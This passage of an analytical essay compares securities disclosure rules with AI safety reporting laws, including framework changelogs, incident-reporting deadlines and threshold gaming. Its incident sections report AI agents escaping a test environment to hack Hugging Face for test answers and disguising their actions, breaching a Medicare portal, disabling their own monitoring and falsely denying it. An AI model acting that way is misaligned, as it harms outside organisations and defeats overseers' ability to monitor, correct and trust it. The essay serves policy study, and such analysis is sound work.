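On the strict standard, developers' accounts failed to fully identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, they missed 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were about as likely to mention a change when it weakened a commitment as when it strengthened one, but they were less likely to make the direction clear when it was a weakening. For example, Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework when it changed its regular review from every six months to at least every twelve months.

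The strict comparison has a p-value of 0.022, but the test assumes that every change is independent. Changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, although some of those pairs had only two or four strengthenings. Zhu does not claim that developers hid anything. Changelog writers may be more interested in what they have added.

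### The AI coders

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude to do the first round of coding, then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. In three further runs of the same model, at least one run disagreed with the reviewed codes on 249 rows. Zhu re-examined all of these, and fresh copies of the model coded them again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models separately coded a sample of fifty.

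The models' codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had materially changed and whether it was stronger or weaker, but much less closely on whether the developer had announced the change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two other models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes for announcement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced".

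The strict rate changed little through these checks, going from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced, so that rate depends heavily on what counts as a mention. Zhu was the only human coder, and all the AI coders came from one developer whose own frameworks were in the sample. Zhu has published the texts and codes, so others can test the results.

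### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material modification, and Europe's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both with a general description that leaves readers to find the individual changes. The rates were no lower in the five revisions published after SB 53 took effect than in the three before it (67 percent against 60 percent on the strict standard), though eight revisions are far too few to judge the law.

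Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would also satisfy the requirement. Anthropic already publishes redlines for some revisions. For the revision that Zhu traced, from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic's written descriptions did not fully identify two of them.

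A redline on its own could recreate the overload problem. If a developer reorganises its framework, the redline will be full of mostly trivial marks, and the reader will still have to work out which ones matter. Even in the short redline that Zhu traced, the direction of two of the five changes was unclear. A separate list of material changes would solve this, but the developer would decide which changes were material enough to include. Requiring both seems best, because a regulator could check the list against the redline and ask about anything missing. This would take little work, since the developer has both versions and knows what it meant to change.

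The duty would also have to cover edits made without a new version number. Developers replaced nine framework files with altered text under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in one file Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that match but don't exceed the most capable ones.

### Good news in AI-related 8-Ks

Developers have less freedom in how they describe a revision than public companies have in announcing AI news, because readers can compare a revised framework with the earlier text. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-5 nano, to classify the 7,440 filings with enough text. It labelled 66.6 percent positive, 18.4 percent negative and 15.1 percent neutral.

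The study describes about two-thirds of the filings as "overwhelmingly positive", but the model used only three labels, which did not measure how positive each filing was. The study also did not compare these filings with 8-Ks on other subjects. Many of the filings announced partnerships, licences and financial results, which tend to be good news whatever the technology.

The imbalance is still what one would expect when companies have so much choice about what to disclose. No item on Form 8-K covers AI incidents, and companies most often used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. Strauss and colleagues propose a dedicated item for AI incidents that have a material effect on the business, modelled on the one for cyberattacks. They also found that 10-Ks provide little of the missing information, citing one analysis in which 56 percent of the 500 largest US companies named AI as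 a risk factor and another study that found such warnings superficial. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period, so they did not have to file either form.

### Machine readers

Software can read every filing on the day it appears, which should make length much less of a problem. It can also compare a new document with an old one. Zhu's AI coders were consistent in finding material changes, the task that investors neglected in "Lazy Prices". There are twelve developers and a few dozen versions, so a journalist or a small nonprofit could check every revision.

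Companies adapt their filings to machine readers. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) counted an internet address as a machine reader if it downloaded filings in large batches. Companies that expected more of these readers wrote filings that were easier for software to process and avoided words that algorithms count as negative.

To show that the software was the reason, Cao and colleagues used the 2011 publication of a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Loughran and McDonald had compiled it because general dictionaries misjudge financial language, where a word like "liability" is often neutral. After the list came out, companies with many machine readers reduced their use of negative words relative to companies with few, and the reduction was greater for words on the list than for words that only a general dictionary treats as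 negative. Such rewording can make a report look less negative even if the company's problems remain.

Modern language models process whole passages, so swapping a few words may not skew their summaries. But an AI developer can run a draft framework through the commercial models its readers will use and revise it until the summary is favorable. Some of those models will be the developer's own. A regulator could make this harder by using several models from different companies and keeping its exact questions private.

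Developers might also disclose more figures if they expect software to read their reports. Dyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Blankespoor, which found that companies reported more numbers after the SEC began to require machine-readable tags in financial reports. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable risk summaries could have a similar benefit if developers use the same categories and units. Otherwise, software will be able to extract the figures but not compare them.

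A summary of the current framework would have missed most of the changes that Zhu found, because it would not show which promises had been deleted. The software has to compare the current framework with the earlier version, which developers do not always keep available. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three when Zhu looked for them. The EU's AI Office receives every update from developers that signed the Code of Practice, so it could run the comparison itself.

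## How long bad news takes to reach the public

Information can be complete and easy to read but still arrive too late. Securities law limits delay by requiring regular reports on fixed dates and short reports after particular events, and AI laws do much the same. In both fields, the length of the delay depends largely on when the reporting deadline starts to run and who decides that an event must be reported. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organizations' systems twice, and neither break-in fit US states' reporting rules well.

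### Why managers hold back bad news

Suppose a company gets news each month that raises or lowers its value by 1 percent. Its managers announce good news at once but hold bad news until they have four months' worth. Each good announcement will raise the share price by 1 percent, and each bad one will lower it by 4 percent.

In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) compared how share prices reacted to good and bad news in announcements such as dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. Prices fell more after bad news than they rose after good news, and the researchers concluded that managers on average delay bad news. But the same pattern would appear if bad events were larger than good ones, or if investors reacted more strongly to them. Some managers also have a reason to release bad news early, because shareholders can sue a company that withholds it.

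Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether managers tend more to disclose bad news or withhold it, partly because researchers can't see the bad news that managers are holding. *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (2018) estimates it from short interest, the number of a company's shares that traders have sold short. Companies with more unexplained short interest disclosed less bad news in their earnings guidance and 8-Ks. This supports the view that managers tend to withhold bad news, provided they knew about the bad news the short sellers were betting on.

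Managers may delay disclosing bad news because they fear for their jobs. *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* (Weeks, 2015) describes a University of Georgia study that links delay to chief executives' worry about how the market will judge them. The study found less delay among executives whose contracts promised severance pay. The head of a safety team could have the same worry when reporting that a safeguard the team designed has failed.

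Other companies' bad news can also affect when a company discloses its own. According to Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012), executives report good news quickly but hold bad news until a lot of bad economic news arrives. A possible explanation from the theory of disclosure cut-offs is that when the whole market falls, investors pay less for silent companies too, so some companies that gained by staying quiet now do better by disclosing.

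### The days before an 8-K

Congress told the SEC in 2002 to require disclosure of important changes "on a rapid and current basis", as Da, Easton and Israelsen note in a study of 8-Ks. But the usual deadline is four business days, so a company that signs a major contract on a Wednesday has until the following Tuesday to report it. Its directors may be able to trade in the meantime.

Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015), in *The 8-K Trading Gap*, collected 15,419 8-Ks for which insiders had traded between the event and the filing. On average, the insiders' trades earned 0.42 percent more than expected. Insiders who bought shares on the open market, which is less common, earned 1.63 percent within a few days. These buyers were also right about the direction of the price reaction more often than not.

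Insiders' expertise might let them beat the market at any time, so the researchers also tested the value of the information itself. They calculated the return from buying a company's shares on the day it signed an agreement with a business partner and selling them just before it disclosed the agreement. The return was 35.4 basis points with no insider involved, so the price had started to move before the public had the news.

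These returns overstate what insiders could keep. Mondaq's *Bills introduced to address 8-K trading gap* reports that the study covered almost 43,000 insider transactions between 2004 and 2014, and that its estimates don't account for a rule against quick round-trip trades by insiders. Much of the evidence also concerns good news, so it is clearer evidence of who benefits from a delay than of a habit of hiding bad news.

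Large investors can use a reporting delay in a similar way. Until 2024, an investor who bought more than 5 percent of a company and might try to influence it had ten days to file a report called Schedule 13D. The SEC has since cut this to five business days. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, used the trading records in these reports to test whether the market noticed activist investors while they were buying. Prices rose on the days the activists bought, but the standard measures of informed trading fell, so shareholders who sold to them had little warning that the buyer knew something they didn't.

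When a company delays reporting an AI incident, other companies with the same weakness could stay unprotected until it does, and they may lose more than traders. This is a good reason to base the reporting deadline on how quickly others can act on a warning.

### A clock that the company starts

Most events reported on Form 8-K, such as a director's resignation, have a clear date. A cyberattack is harder to date, because a company may find an intruder weeks before it understands the damage. Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in July 2023 and put into effect that December, therefore counts the four-business-day reporting deadline from when the company determines that the incident is material. The company must decide whether it is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. It must then describe the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the business.

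This spares companies from reporting before they know anything useful, but it also gives them some control over the deadline. A company can investigate an attack for three weeks, then file within four days and still comply, as long as three weeks was reasonable. If it decides the attack is immaterial, the four-day deadline never applies.

Some of the first filings came sooner than the rule required. Microsoft detected an intrusion by state-backed hackers on January 12, 2024 and filed under Item 1.05 a week later, saying it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to have a material effect. Several other companies did the same. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division, Erik Gerding, asked companies to report such attacks under the voluntary Item 8.01 instead, so that investors would not mistake them for material ones. The companies that filed early may have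 been cautious about a new rule or wanted to announce the attack before someone else did.

AT&T learned on April 19, 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records, and disclosed this twelve weeks later, on July 12. The Justice Department had twice approved a delay under the disclosure rule's exception for national security and public safety. An AI law would probably need a similar exception, since an early public report could reveal a weakness that other developers have not yet fixed.

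These filings can't show how well companies apply the materiality test, because a company that wrongly judges an attack immaterial may not file anything about it. Amir and colleagues found evidence that companies tended to withhold the more severe attacks, but it predates the rule. Testing whether the rule has helped would require a similar comparison with attacks that outsiders discovered later.

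### Quarterly and half-yearly reports

Periodic reports limit the delay for news that no 8-K item covers. If such news is equally likely to arise on any day, the average delay until the end of the reporting period is six and a half weeks with quarterly reports and 13 weeks with half-yearly reports. The time it takes to prepare the report adds to this delay.

Critics of quarterly reporting argue that it makes managers too concerned with the next set of results. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) studied US companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. The companies that began reporting more often cut investment substantially compared with those whose schedule did not change, and the pattern of cuts suggested short-term thinking.

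More recent British evidence points the other way. The UK required quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014, though companies could describe their business instead of publishing full accounts. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no significant effect on investment when the requirement began or ended. Companies that had to start reporting quarterly attracted more analysts and gave more forecasts. By the end of 2015, after the requirement had ended, fewer than one in ten had stopped reporting quarterly. The British study is closer to today's conditions than the US study, which covers markets of sixty years ago, but the UK change was smaller and the updates it required were less demanding.

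The US quarterly reporting requirement is under review. In September 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, supported letting companies choose between the two.

The worry about short-term thinking has less force for AI safety reports. The quarterly summaries that California requires on the risks of internal AI use are confidential and contain no profit figure, so investors can't compare them with a forecast. A stronger objection to long intervals is that a developer can train, test and use a new model internally in less than six months. However, SB 53 requires these summaries to cover only a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, so they may leave out smaller incidents. The state relies on a separate duty to report incidents.

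### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models, working as a large group of agents, left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI realized the intruders were its own models only after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in.

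OpenAI then disclosed its part in the attack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This looks a little like the clustering of bad news in financial markets, since an embarrassing incident attracts less attention when a competitor has just had one. But the attack also gave Anthropic and Meta a reason to search their own records, and they may have reported the escapes as soon as they found them.

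California had no power to require a report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the state had judged the attack to be below SB 53's threshold. The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explains why. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
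- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody, and nothing suggests property damage anywhere near the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

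The fourth trigger comes closest to applying, because it requires no injury. Some agents tried to disguise what they had done, though according to Hochberg, OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its monitors see. The trigger excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this one was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion might not apply. The last condition is harder to meet, because someone would have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and SB 53 gives no method for doing so.

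### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was therefore at least nine weeks. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

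The delay could include both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it then took to tell the government. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second. In the Hugging Face case, slow discovery was clearly a problem, because the victim noticed the attack before the developer knew it was responsible.

### Deadlines and triggers compared

New York and Illinois use the same four triggers as California but require faster reports. The New York State Senate's text gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The "or" leaves it unclear whether a developer that already has the facts can wait for its own formal determination. The Illinois General Assembly's bill removed this ambiguity by keeping only the reasonable-belief test, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency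 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same test in the signed act. This test gives a developer less room to postpone the deadline than the SEC's cyberattack rule does, because the reporting period begins once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if it avoids drawing a conclusion from them.

All three states also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to the appropriate authority, such as the police.

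The European rules cover more kinds of harm. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance that the AI Act's Article 55 duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose models is separate from the Article 73 duty on high-risk AI systems. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets four deadlines for an initial report: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

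| Rule | What starts the clock | Time for first report | Hugging Face attack | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Not covered, according to the state | Probably not covered |
| RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Not covered if read as California reads SB 53 | Probably not covered |
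| Illinois Act | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Not covered if read as California reads SB 53 | Probably not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness of the model's involvement | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably covered | Possibly covered, but the report would go to the EU |

The New York and Illinois laws were not in force in 2026, so the table shows what they would have required. Their deadlines are four-fifths shorter than California's, but neither law would have required a report of either incident, because the laws don't cover events of that kind.

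The Code would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack because it names cyberattacks and applies to a model's entire life cycle, including testing before release. But OpenAI could argue that an internal research model falls outside the AI Act, which applies to models placed on the EU market. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* adds that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, which gives developers some leeway. The Commission also could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and by then the attack was over.

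European rules would have required a report of the Medicare breach only if a breach with minor effects counts as serious. If it does, and if OpenAI knew of the breach in June, the AI Office would have heard by early July. Australia would still have needed its own reporting rule, or an arrangement for the AI Office to pass on the warning.

The Code also requires much more detail than California does. An initial report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days. California's reporting form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

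The public would learn little from any of these reports. New York and Illinois, like California, will keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymized annual totals, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So the public might not learn of an incident reported to California in February 2027 until January 2028, and even then would not learn the developer's name. A prompt private report can help officials respond, but other companies will get no warning unless those officials pass one on.

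### Reporting incidents before anyone is hurt

Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the governor made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower law, as Pho reported. SB 1047 would have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including some in which a model acted without a user's request. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would have been more likely to qualify under SB 1047, because the bill didn't require a death before an incident had to be reported. The developer would still have initially judged whether the risk had increased.

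OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on August 21 to extend it to models in training or evaluation. According to Constantin, the company wants the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would fit the Hugging Face attack well. It is also easier to apply than a test based on catastrophic risk, because a court can ask whose controls the model could bypass without estimating the chance of a disaster. Because it says "could," it might also cover near misses. OpenAI made the request at least seven weeks after the Medicare breach, which the Australian government still did not know about. The definition might cover that breach too, if the law applied to the model and the agent could reach confidential data.

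The proposal would also require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. This matters at least as much as the definition, because no deadline starts until someone knows about an incident. Victims could also help by reporting what happened to them. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the state is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore the rest. Hugging Face could have described the break-in to officials, but it had no obvious way to prove whose agents were responsible.

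A trigger limited to third parties would miss some failures inside a developer. In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. Neither case involved another company's controls. SB 53's fourth trigger might apply to the case with the false denial, but only if the agent's deception helped to undermine the monitoring and demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

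These cases became public because OpenAI chose to publish them. By October 16 it had released 19 accounts of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No American law required this much disclosure, and other developers can use the accounts to check their own systems. But OpenAI also decided when to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many cases it left out. The accounts include incidents from before the Hugging Face attack, so officials might have had a warning if developers had already been required to report internal failures.

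California will soon have a chance to reconsider its triggers. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urges the state to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. A broader trigger would produce more reports, some of them trivial, for officials to sort through. But an office with even a few technical staff could handle nineteen accounts from one of the largest developers, and requiring only a short first report, with more detail for serious cases, would keep the burden small.

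## How companies manage reported numbers and legal thresholds

A company can report on time, cover every required item and still influence the figures it reports. It can also arrange its business so that a rule does not apply. Economists look for both by counting how many companies fall just on the favorable side of a threshold, such as zero profit or the size at which a law begins to apply. The AI laws also set thresholds, and developers mostly measure their own position relative to them.

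### The missing small losses

A company's profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers won't pay. A company heading for a tiny loss can often report a tiny profit instead by making those estimates slightly more optimistic. Outsiders usually can't tell from one company's accounts whether it did this, but they may be able to tell from thousands of companies' accounts that some did.

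Suppose you would expect about 100 companies a year in each $1 million band of profit or loss near zero. If 60 companies report a loss of less than $1 million and 140 report a profit of less than $1 million, then about 40 have probably turned a small loss into a small profit. Economists call this pile-up bunching. The estimate assumes that without manipulation, the number of companies would change smoothly from one band to the next. It can't identify the companies that manipulated their results or show how they did it.

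Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few US companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases in earnings and unusually many small increases.

Critics replied that the researchers' arithmetic could have created the gap. To compare large and small companies, researchers often divide profit by market value, and investors pay less for companies that lose money. Suppose one company earns $1 million and is worth $50 million, while another loses $1 million and is worth $20 million. After the division, the first has a profit of 2 percent and the second a loss of 5 percent. Only the profit now looks small, although both amounts were $1 million. Some loss-making companies may also drop out of the sample because their data are incomplete.

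Defenders of the finding answer that the gap also appears in earnings per share, which companies report directly and which isn't divided by market value. This makes it hard to dismiss the gap as an artefact. It is less clear how companies avoid the losses. Researchers looked for unusual accounting estimates among companies with small profits but could not confirm that these were the main cause of the gap.

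Companies can also raise profit by changing how they run the business. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found signs of this among companies with small profits, which may have offered discounts to bring sales forward or made more goods than they could sell. Overproduction raises profit because accounting rules spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. If a factory with $1 million of fixed costs makes and sells 10,000 units, the whole $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 12,500 units and still sells 10,000, only $800,000 does, and the rest is recorded as part of the value of unsold stock. Profit rises by $200,000 and the accounts are correct, but the company has paid to make 2,500 units it hasn't sold.

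### What finance executives say they would do

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked executives directly about these choices. They received survey answers from 401 companies, mostly in late 2003, and interviewed 20 executives. About 300 public companies answered the main questions.

The executives were asked what their company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. Eighty percent agreed that it might cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent agreed that it might delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8 percent agreed that it might change its accounting assumptions. In response to a separate question, 78 percent said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next.

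Another question described a project that would earn 16 percent at a company whose capital costs 12 percent, so it was worth doing. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average stated chance of going ahead | Executives certain to go ahead | Executives certain not to |
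|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% | 4% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% | 10% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% | 14% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% | 20% |

Executives' likelihood of accepting the project drops most when it would make the company miss the target. Graham and colleagues describe the 59 percent in one place as the share of executives who would accept the project, but it is the average of the probabilities the executives gave. Executives were even less likely to accept the project in the last row, where the company will miss the target by 50 cents anyway. If only the target mattered, they would have little reason to turn down a good project over another 10 cents. They seem to dislike reporting lower earnings at any level, as well as missing the target.

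Their main reason was what a miss would suggest to investors. Investors assume that a healthy company can always find another cent per share, so a miss looks like a sign of deeper trouble. As one executive put it, "if you see one cockroach, you immediately assume that there are hundreds". As in unraveling, investors suspect the worst, but here their suspicion pushes companies to manage their numbers. If all other companies manage their numbers, one that reports candidly looks worse than it is.

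Only about one in ten invited executives took part in the survey, and they answered hypothetical questions. The survey also came soon after the Enron scandal, when few people would have wanted to admit to adjusting the accounts. But one executive gave a more lasting reason to change business decisions instead of the accounts: auditors can challenge an accounting choice, but they can't easily challenge a decision to postpone research. A strict audit of AI safety reports might likewise push a developer to change which tests it runs instead of how it describes them.

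### Choosing which AI results to report

An AI developer has more control over a test score than a company has over its profit, because the developer can run the test many times, on many versions of a model, and publish one result. According to Hochberg, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

Picking the best of 27 scores exaggerates quality even if every score was measured honestly. Suppose the 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best score will be about 20 points too high. Real variants differ, so some of the top variant's lead will be genuine, and choosing the best version to release is ordinary product development. But readers who see only one score can't allow for the other 26. A developer could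 solve much of this problem by stating how many versions it tested.

A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, since a high one could oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. It can lower the score by testing less thoroughly, for example by allowing the model fewer attempts at each task. A model with a 10 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the developer's framework sets the danger level at 50 percent, the developer would pass with one attempt per task and fail with ten, though both scores would be accurate.

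Bunching is unlikely to reveal this, because the method needs hundreds or thousands of results measured in the same way. Only about a dozen companies publish safety frameworks, and each sets its own thresholds. Anthropic's private indicator of 1.97 would interest a bunching researcher because it is just under the factor of 2 that the company said it had not reached, but one figure isn't enough to show a pattern.

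Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined how well the AI field documents its test results. They collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as how the evaluator prompted the model and how much randomness it allowed in the answers. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5 percent of cases. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same thing, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6 percent of the fields and the developers none.

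For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a result, so readers usually had no other score to compare it with. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. Different evaluation settings could explain much of this disagreement, even if no one chose settings to raise a score.

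These figures show that a developer could choose favorable settings without most readers noticing, but they don't measure how often developers do so. They also cover all kinds of benchmarks, and developers may document safety tests better or worse than other tests. The argument that developers adjust safety results to land on the favorable side of a threshold rests on the evidence about earnings and on developers having similar incentives.

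### Staying small

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on internal controls are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. From 2003 the SEC repeatedly postponed the rules for companies whose "public float", the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the outside audit of their controls. A company just below the threshold therefore had a reason not to grow.

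Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied how companies stayed below the public float limit for an exemption. They compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that had to comply, before and after the exemption began. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second fiscal quarter. The SEC measures public float on the last day of that quarter, so a temporary fall in the share price could keep a company exempt for another year.

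These companies made themselves look worse, the opposite of what companies do to avoid reporting a small loss. The effects were weaker among companies further below the threshold, which makes it more likely that the exemption caused the effects. Gao and colleagues did not try to establish whether managers were saving shareholders money or avoiding scrutiny.

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, measured how common this was, using float figures from companies' 10-Ks. Before 2003 there was no bunching at $75 million. From 2003 to 2015, 151 more annual reports showed a float between $66 million and $75 million than the roughly 1,121 expected without bunching, an excess of about 13 percent. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010. Some companies may also have stayed below the threshold only by changing how they classified their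 shares. Dharmapala cites a 2016 study by Gao, which found that companies facing higher compliance costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowers the reported float.

Researchers can also use bunching to estimate how much a rule costs companies. A company that would naturally have a float of $76 million can get below a $75 million threshold cheaply, while one at $100 million would have to distort its finances badly. At some float between these, avoiding the rule costs as much as complying. If the companies bunched just below the threshold seem to include some that would otherwise have had floats of up to $80 million, then complying costs a company with an $80 million float about as much as reducing its float to $75 million would.

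Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, applied this reasoning to three thresholds. They estimated that each set of rules cost companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of their market value, and that together the rules cost the median US public company 4.3 percent. Under other reasonable assumptions, the total ranged from 2.1 to 6.3 percent. In an earlier draft (2022), they found that companies had shrunk their float mainly by replacing shares with debt, so they based their estimate of the cost of shrinking on another study's estimate of the harm from carrying too much debt.

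Dharmapala is more sceptical that these rules are a heavy burden, because so few companies tried to avoid them. Little bunching could mean that complying costs little or that shrinking to avoid the rules costs a lot, and the amount of bunching doesn't show which. The 4.3 percent figure depends on the borrowed estimate to separate these explanations, so it is much less certain than the finding that some companies bunched. It also covers only the cost to companies, not any benefit to the wider market. Even at that cost, according to the draft, the rules could explain only about 7 percent of the fall in the rate at which private companies went public after 2000.

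### Leaving the public markets

Some companies stop reporting altogether. A US company can "go dark" by withdrawing its shares from SEC registration while investors continue to trade them in a less regulated market. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) covers a period when a company could do this if it had fewer than 300 shareholders of record, or fewer than 500 if it also had few assets. A broker holding shares for thousands of customers counted as one shareholder of record, so some fairly widely held companies qualified.

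About 480 companies went dark between 1998 and 2004, roughly 300 of them in 2003 and 2004, after Sarbanes-Oxley. Their managers usually said they wanted to save money, but share prices fell about 10 percent on average when companies announced the decision. Investors may have concluded that these companies had poor prospects, and many were in financial trouble. But companies with weak outside oversight and plenty of spare cash were also more likely to go dark, and few companies that did so kept publishing information on their websites, even though this would have cost little. Saving money doesn't explain these patterns very well, so some insiders probably wanted less scrutiny.

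A 1999 rule led to a similar exit from the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation system for small companies' shares. Some of these companies had never filed reports with the SEC. The rule, phased in by June 2000, required companies to file or lose their place on the board, although their shares could still trade on another system called the Pink Sheets (SEC, *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule*, 2004). *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that the cost of compliance forced smaller companies off the board. For companies that had already been filing, share prices rose and shares became easier to trade.

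The rule therefore improved the remaining market, but investors in the companies that left still had no SEC filings. The closest AI equivalent to going dark is keeping a model for internal use, which means the developer does not have to publish a transparency report under SB 53. This is harder to accept than a company going dark because the model could still harm outsiders.

### Staying below SB 53's thresholds

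A developer could try to stay below SB 53's threshold for coverage, 10^26 computing operations, or its threshold for heavier duties, $500 million in revenue.

Engineers estimate the computing used to train a typical language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on, and by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so using another 15 percent at that stage would raise the total to about 1.04 × 10^26, and the law would cover the model.

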